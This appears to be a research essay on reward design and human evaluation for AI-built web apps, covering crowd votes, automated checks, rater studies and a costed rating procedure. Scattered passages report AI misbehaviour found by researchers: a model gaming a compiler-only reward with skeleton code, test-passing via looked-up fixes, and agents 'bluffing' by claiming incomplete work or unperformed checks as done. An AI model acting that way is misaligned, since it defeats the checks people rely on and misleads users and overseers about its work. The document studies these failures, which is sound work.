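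The interactive judge led to better apps by the team's own measures. The team had an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus build four apps per request, kept the one the judge rated best, and trained the model further on the selected apps. The model's score in the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The larger Qwen3.7-Max, whose training also used this reward, placed fourth on Code Arena when it came out, behind only Claude models. Many other things affected that result, but using a reward without crowd votes evidently did not prevent the model from doing well with voters.

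The Qwen team is sceptical of reward models that learn from user feedback. It argues that users want very different things and leave much unsaid, so a single score loses part of what they meant, and the model in training exploits what the score misses as it gets stronger. Instead of using a reward model, the team trained a coding assistant directly on the reactions of engineers who used it at work.

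### Rewards without crowd votes

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model as the reward. The model scored three screenshots of each page, taken just after loading, one second later and two seconds later. If any required screenshot was invalid, the reward was zero. The reward also fell for answers longer than 12,000 tokens, reaching zero at 14,000, which directly limits growth in length.

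The share of pages that rendered rose from about 40% to about 80% during training. Five people then compared the trained 7-billion-parameter model with its starting version on 100 tasks. By majority vote, the trained model was better on 50, equal on 30 and worse on 20, which is direct evidence that people preferred its results. But for their automated tests, Li, Zhang and colleagues rely on ArtifactsBench's agreement with engineers and with WebDev Arena's ranking, so those tests still depend indirectly on crowd votes.

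Three screenshots of an untouched page can show animation, but they can't show whether a button works. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoder*, went further and had a separate program build, run and inspect each finished app. Their reward is

reward = G × (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ)

Each v measures how fully the app meets one requirement, from 0 to 1, and each w is that requirement's weight. G is 1 if the app builds and renders and 0 otherwise, so a failed app gets no reward, however good its code looks. Because the reward has a fixed scale, penalties don't have to be fitted to an arbitrary range of scores.

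On the researchers' own benchmark of 40 projects, the trained model met 72.8% of requirements by weight, up from 64.8% before training. It delivered a running app for all 40 projects, while the starting model did so for 38. Among delivered apps only, the improvement is about 4.6 points rather than 8.

On the outside benchmark Vision2Web, the average score rose from 41.1 to 62.4. The gain came from delivering more apps, as the share delivered rose from 48.5% to 80.3%. The average score among delivered apps fell from about 85 to 78, perhaps because the additional apps came from harder requests.

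Other projects also reward how the page works in use. *WebGen-Agent* (2025) combines scores for screenshots with scores from an agent that operates the site. *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (2025) reports that a reward with execution and interaction checks consistently beat one that scored only the static result.

An interactive reward also has to distinguish the tester's mistakes from the app's faults, or training would penalise apps for the tester's missed clicks. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the screen before and after each action, and its rubric distinguishes a click that missed its target from a button that failed to respond. It also treats a game as working correctly when it rejects an illegal move.

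Specific checks can also guide repairs without further training. Chi and colleagues had GPT 5.6 Luna fix known faults in games over five rounds. When it could play the games between rounds, it repaired 75.5% of the broken requirements, compared with 55.4% when it could only reread the code. The stronger GPT 5.6 Sol judged whether the repairs worked, so some may fail when a person plays.

### Checks can fail too

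Models also exploit rewards that contain no votes. *BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write React apps and tried a reward based only on a compiler and a linter, a program that flags suspicious code. The model learned to write a minimal skeleton with a header and a few input fields, followed by nonsense. About 74% of the apps compiled, but their visual quality stopped improving, and one example in the paper renders as a blank page. The researchers had to add an LLM judge that read the code and assessed whether it did what the user had asked.

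Models can also game tests. In the Qwen team's work on repairing existing software, 28.57% of attempts passed the tests while using a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the original fix online. The figure fell to 0.56% after training that penalised such shortcuts.

A badly designed penalty can discourage a model from revising its work. *ReLook*'s app builder could ask for feedback and revise its page, and at first it lost points when a revision made the page worse. It began revising less often, so *ReLook* dropped the penalty and instead discarded revisions that did not improve the score.

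### Arena's image models

No published experiment on web apps compares votes alone, checks alone and both together. Arena has made this comparison for image generation. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about five million votes and used it to improve FLUX.2-dev, an open image model. They combined the reward model with a checklist of what the user requested and, where the request required strict adherence, a check for unwanted additions.

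An LLM judge compared the results with images from the starting model:

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Checklist only | 36.6% |
| Votes only | 50.7% |
| Votes and checklist | 58.9% |
| Votes, checklist and check for additions | 64.2% |
| The same with vetoes for known exploits | 63.5% |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0% |

Training needed both the votes and the checklist. The model trained on votes alone was no better than the starting model, even at its best checkpoint. Its images still looked good but increasingly left out things the user had requested. Training on the checklist alone was worse, because the images lost detail and style.

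The vetoes targeted habits the researchers had found in 205 failures, such as adding garbled text or making a storybook illustration look like a photograph. If a detector finds one of these habits in an image, the image loses any positive score from the vote-trained reward model, but avoiding the habits adds no reward. When Ban and colleagues instead rewarded the model for avoiding them, the win rate was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto.

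However, the veto improved the win rate only when the researchers averaged the weights of the models trained with and without it.

People also voted on the averaged model in live battles. It scored 1,202, 69 points above the starting model, which corresponds to winning about 60% of battles between them. These votes are stronger evidence that people prefer the new model than Chi and colleagues have for web apps, where only an automated judge compared the results.

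More votes helped, but with diminishing returns. When votes were combined with the checklist and the check for additions, the win rate was 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. The web app reward used 20,160 votes, near the bottom of this range, so more votes might improve it too. But they would not reveal faults that voters rarely encounter, which are much more common in apps than in images because people can see a whole image at once.

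### The part votes can supply

Votes are most useful for choosing between apps that run and do what the user asked. They carry information about layout, style and ease of use that is hard to write as a list of checks. They also show how people want a model to interpret a vague request. A program can determine whether an app builds, and a tester can determine whether a requested feature works, so a combined reward does not need votes for either.

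The to-do list shows how a vote-trained reward, a checklist and a veto could work together. Suppose app A looks better but loses its tasks on reload, while app B is plainer but saves them. On a standardised scale, the vote-trained reward gives A +1 and B −1, and a checklist that includes a reload gives A −1 and B +1. Adding the two scores with equal weight gives both apps 0. A veto for lost data would cancel A's +1 from the votes, leaving A at −1 and B at 0. A's better design would then no longer make up for the lost tasks, but design would still decide between two apps that both save their data.

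In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks models by the factual accuracy of their answers as well as by human preference. For web apps, the equivalent of the accuracy check would be a test of whether the features work.

The weak point of any such reward is the checklist, because someone has to think of each check, such as the reload. Votes can help find missing checks. If an app builder's apps pass every check but keep losing battles, developers can examine the winning apps and add checks for what they find.

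## How else can human judgement of generated apps be collected?

A vote between two generated apps shows which one someone preferred, but not whether the other lost because of a broken button or a dull colour scheme. Researchers have tried to learn more by asking people about each quality separately, recruiting professionals, and recording what people do with a model's output while they work. Each method addresses some weakness of the ordinary vote, but usually yields fewer judgements or requires a less natural setting.

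### Separate questions after an assigned task

In *From Prompt to Product*, Ortiz, Hill and colleagues (2025) gave 96 requests to each of three commercial app builders (Replit, Bolt and Firebase Studio). They then recruited people through a survey platform to try the apps two at a time. Unlike voters on Code Arena, these raters were given specific tasks, such as adding "Lisinopril" for 9:00 AM to a medication reminder app.

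Each rater did the task in app A, rated how clear the app's purpose was and how easy the task was, and then did the same with app B. After rating both, the rater saw the apps side by side and compared them on visual appeal, visual fit with the task, ease of use and trust, with the option to answer "no preference". The main results cover 1,071 comparisons from 205 raters who passed the quality checks and saw both apps load.

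| Question | Firebase Studio won | Bolt won | Replit won | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual appeal | 45.5% | 36.8% | 28.9% | 27% |
| Visual fit | 45.1% | 33.9% | 28.9% | 29% |
| Ease of use | 42.5% | 31.7% | 26.0% | 34% |
| Trust | 41.2% | 29.2% | 22.7% | 39% |

Each win rate is the share of a builder's own comparisons that it won. The last column is calculated from the win rates and the number of comparisons per builder.

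The builders ranked in the same order on all four qualities. Ortiz and colleagues nevertheless describe in their abstract a persistent gap between visual polish and functional reliability, which these comparisons don't show. With only three builders, it is hard to know whether Firebase Studio was really better at everything or whether its looks improved people's opinion of the rest. Individual apps may also have been better on some qualities than others, as in WebCraftBench, but Ortiz and colleagues report results by builder, not how often a rater preferred the looks of one app and the ease of use of the other.

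The "no preference" column may be the most useful part of the table because it shows that raters saw a difference in looks more often than in ease or trust. Raters can therefore base an overall vote on looks more often, even if they would rank function first when asked.

Firebase Studio broke the pattern when raters judged ease straight after the task, coming last with 3.68 out of 5, behind Bolt (3.81) and Replit (3.85). Ortiz and colleagues conclude that people struggle to rate a single app and that only side-by-side comparisons are reliable. But if the ratings were simply insensitive, they should show no difference, and they show one in the opposite direction.

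This result may be due to chance. The study tested four such differences, and by chance alone about one set of four in nine would include a difference at least as strong as Firebase Studio's deficit to Bolt (p = 0.029). The samples also differ, because the single ratings include apps whose rival failed to load. Seeing the two designs side by side may also have changed how raters remembered the task. The published questionnaire lists the two questions about looks before the one about ease, so a repeat of the study could reverse that order for half the raters.

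The assigned task did not make people test for longer. Raters who passed the checks completed 9.7 comparisons on average in a survey limited to 15 minutes. They therefore spent at most about a minute and a half on each comparison, which included two tasks and eleven questions. That is half the median time in the Code Arena dataset. The task directed raters to a specific function, but only one they could try in seconds.

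Paid raters also have more reason than volunteers to answer carelessly. Every rater began with a control comparison between Wikipedia, where they had to search for Albert Einstein, and a page that failed to load. Of the 404 people who had passed a first filter for time and speed, 199 did not give the expected answers. Some may have misunderstood the form. But these 199 reported that both apps had loaded in 70% of their later comparisons, compared with 54% for the others, so many of them probably didn't notice or care when an app failed to load.

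### Asking professionals

In UI-Bench, Jung and colleagues asked 194 hand-picked professionals a single question: "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" The wording was meant to separate the experts' professional standards from their personal taste. They could not choose a tie. Since 89% of them had never used an AI tool to build a site or an app, few would have recognised a tool by its style.

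Experts are scarce, and the ones who voted in this study were volunteers. Jung and colleagues suggested that each expert cast 60 votes over two sessions on different days, but the average was 21. The study collected 4,075 votes in total, less than 1% of the number of battles used for Code Arena's September 2026 ranking.

It is unclear how much this expertise improved consistency. Jung and colleagues give intervals for the tools' scores but no rate of agreement between the experts, and they cite earlier research that found only moderate agreement about aesthetics. They could calculate a rate from their own data, because ten tools and 30 requests make 1,350 different pairs, with an average of three votes each. A panel of experts can differ widely in taste, as Peng and colleagues found with mobile screens.

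Bolt and Replit are the only pair of tools that both studies compared, and Bolt did better with both the experts and the survey takers. In UI-Bench, the experts chose Bolt in 48.9% of its comparisons and Replit in 38.9% of its own. In Ortiz and colleagues' survey, Bolt came out ahead of Replit on all four questions. This is only one comparison, though, and Jung and colleagues warn that experts' taste matches that of ordinary users only moderately.

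UI-Bench provides little evidence about whether the apps work, and Jung and colleagues limit their claims to visual craft. A third of the requests were for apps that save data, but the experts had no task to carry out in them. The researchers also gave each tool up to two attempts per request, with up to two repairs per attempt, to get something on the screen. This was fair for a design contest, but it removed most failures to start. A professional would presumably refuse to deliver a shop that loses its orders, but expertise in typography does not help them detect that fault.

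### Choices made during work

Both studies asked people to judge apps they had no use for. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected choices from programmers who needed the code. Its free extension for the code editor VS Code shows two completions for the code a programmer is writing. The programmer presses Tab to insert the upper one or Shift+Tab to insert the lower one, and the extension records the choice as a vote. A programmer who likes neither keeps typing.

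The chosen code goes into the programmer's own project, so the vote has a small consequence. There are no sample prompts, and nobody has to invent a request to test the models. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding board, but of 0.10, −0.15 and −0.10 with three benchmarks that use fixed problems. Chi, Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to more realistic tasks and users. The direction of the difference is plausible, but ten models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.6 to 0.7, and a measured correlation of 0.62 is compatible with one from about 0 to 0.9.

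The evidence is stronger that the kind of work affects win rates. When the researchers compared front-end and back-end work with algorithm problems, 28 of 90 possible win-rate changes passed their threshold for being substantial. Only 6 did when they compared Python with other languages.

The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions, and well under 1% of them led to a vote. Users voted less often when they had to wait longer, so the researchers had to favour faster pairs of models, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. When a programmer keeps typing without voting, it is unclear whether both completions were bad or the programmer was quicker.

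The median vote also came seven seconds after the completions appeared. People doing real work have a reason to care about the code, but they vote before they have run it. Chi, Chen and colleagues suggest that future work measure whether accepted code survives later editing. The equivalent for a generated app would be whether its user still has it online a month later.

### What users write to an agent

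Arena follows people for longer in Agent Mode, where a session can run to hundreds of turns. The Agent Arena leaderboard, which Arena launched in June 2026, dropped votes between pairs. Arena instead assigns a random model to each session and compares the outcomes of that model's sessions with those of an average model. Random assignment should spread demanding users and difficult projects evenly across models in the long run.

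The leaderboard began with five signals. Since an update on 18 November 2026, Arena has used four, with equal weight:

- Task Completion, previously called Confirmed Success, uses the last approve or disapprove button the user pressed for a task.
- Praise vs Complaint compares how often the user's messages praise the work ("looks great") and how often they complain ("this is broken").
- Steerability is how often the agent's next response to a correction satisfies the user.
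- Bash Reliability is how quickly the agent recovers after its own mistake makes a command fail.

Collecting feedback while users work on their own projects avoids several problems with battles. Users see no rival app beside theirs, so a more colourful design can't distract them. They don't learn the model's name, even after giving feedback. They can also report a fault on the tenth turn that they missed on the first.

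The signals can rank models differently, so the overall ranking can differ from users' judgement of the finished work. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November and covering 1,064,228 sessions, Claude Fable 5.2 was 158 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 overall but eight points behind it on Task Completion. Fable's lead therefore came from the other three signals, one of which, Bash Reliability, doesn't depend on the user's opinion.

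Complaints come only from users who notice a fault and stay long enough to write about it. Suppose 20 of 100 apps from one model lose their data on reload. If one user in five reloads during the session, and half of those who find the fault complain, Arena records two complaints. Suppose another model puts a button in the wrong place in 10 of 100 apps. If every user of those apps notices and half complain, Arena records five complaints. The second model looks worse, although its fault is rarer and less serious. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because the difference comes from how visible the faults are.

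An agent's own messages can also hide a fault. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the agent may approve the task and thank it. In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, based on 90,000 sessions, which counts false claims of completion among other failures. It reported that even leading models sometimes claimed to have made checks they never performed. False claims could therefore raise a model's Task Completion score while lowering its Alignment Index score.

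Arena may also switch models mid-session if a response is likely to fail. This is convenient for the user, but it could hide some of the worst failures, depending on how Arena scores such sessions.

### A proposal for a better vote

The procedure proposed below combines parts of these studies with the evidence on hidden faults and noisy votes, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Before anyone opens the apps, a developer writes two or three tasks based on the user's request. At least one requires a reload.
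2. Each rater completes the tasks in both apps and spends at least four minutes in each, including some time to explore freely.
3. Straight after each app, the rater records what worked. After both, the rater votes on which app works better, then on which looks better, and finally on which they would rather use. The first two votes allow ties.
4. Three people judge every pair.
5. One comparison in six is between a working app and a copy with a planted fault.

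For an expense tracker, the task could be to enter three expenses, reload the page and type in the total the app then displays. The answer shows whether the rater did the task and whether the app kept the data. A minimum time alone would not show either, since a rater can leave the page open without using the app.

Raters get free time because assigned tasks narrow what they look for. If every rater follows the same steps, three people can miss the same broken export button. The developer who writes the tasks may also expect things the user never wanted, which was also a problem with rubric-guided relabelling. Raters can still disagree with the tasks when they answer the final question, about which app they would rather use.

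The published results should report the votes on looks and function separately. A bank and a photographer need different things from a website, so any fixed weighting of the two votes would suit only one of them.

Collecting votes from several raters reduces the effect of random mistakes. If each rater is right about function 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time. If raters often split two to one on looks but rarely on function, much of their disagreement is probably a matter of taste.

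If three raters all fail to test a feature, they will still agree on the wrong answer, and researchers can measure how often this happens only by planting faults in the apps. The faults should range from obvious to subtle, but researchers should use only the obvious ones to exclude careless raters. If they also excluded everyone who missed a subtle fault, the remaining raters would be unusually observant, and the study would overstate how much people notice.

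### What would a usable label cost?

Most of the cost comes from judgements that researchers cannot use. Ortiz and colleagues kept 1,071 of the 4,410 comparisons they collected, fewer than one in four. Two cheap steps should reduce this waste.

One option is to test raters before hiring them for a full session. Another is to check automatically that both apps in a pair load. Ortiz and colleagues ran such a check, though they didn't use it to select apps for the raters. It flagged 57 of the 73 apps that participants reported as missing. Participants saw 197 of the 213 apps that passed. If failures are independent, both apps should appear in (197/213)², or 86%, of pairs where both pass.

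The other assumptions are guesses that a researcher would have to replace with real prices:

- A rater costs $20 an hour, including the recruitment platform's fee.
- A comparison takes ten minutes, so an hour contains five real pairs and one with a planted fault.
- Half of the candidates pass a paid five-minute test, as about half passed Ortiz and colleagues' control comparison.
- Writing the tasks takes a developer ten minutes per usable pair, at $60 an hour.

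| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Session and screening | $20 + 2 tests × $1.67 | $23.33 |
| Usable judgements per session | 5 × 0.86 | 4.3 |
| Cost per usable judgement | $23.33 / 4.3 | $5.43 |
| Three judgements of one pair | 3 × $5.43 | $16.28 |
| Writing the tasks | 10 minutes at $60 an hour | $10.00 |
| Cost per finished pair | $16.28 + $10.00 | $26.28 |

If researchers paid for full sessions and then discarded the careless half, a usable judgement would cost $9.30 instead of $5.43. Shortening comparisons to five minutes would lower the cost to about $2.70, but it would also remove much of the testing that the procedure is meant to add.

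A study of 500 pairs would cost about $13,000, plus perhaps a few hundred dollars to make the broken copies. It would include about 350 comparisons with planted faults, enough to estimate the overall share of raters who notice them to within about five percentage points. Estimates for each type of fault would be less precise.

Building the apps could nearly double the cost. The median coding task in Agent Mode costs $8.60 with Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting, so 1,000 apps at that price would add $8,600. With Claude Fable 5.2, at $33.11 per task, they would add about $33,000.

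Researchers could avoid that expense by drawing the 500 pairs at random from finished Code Arena battles. Judging all of the roughly 480,000 battles behind the September ranking this way would cost over $12 million, but a sample would be enough to check the ordinary votes. Each pair would already have a vote from the person who made the request. Researchers could compare those votes with the new verdicts on function to estimate how often they match, with a margin of error of about four points rather than about ten, as in the relabelling study of 100 battles. They should also record which apps in the sample fail the loading check, so that those failures still count.
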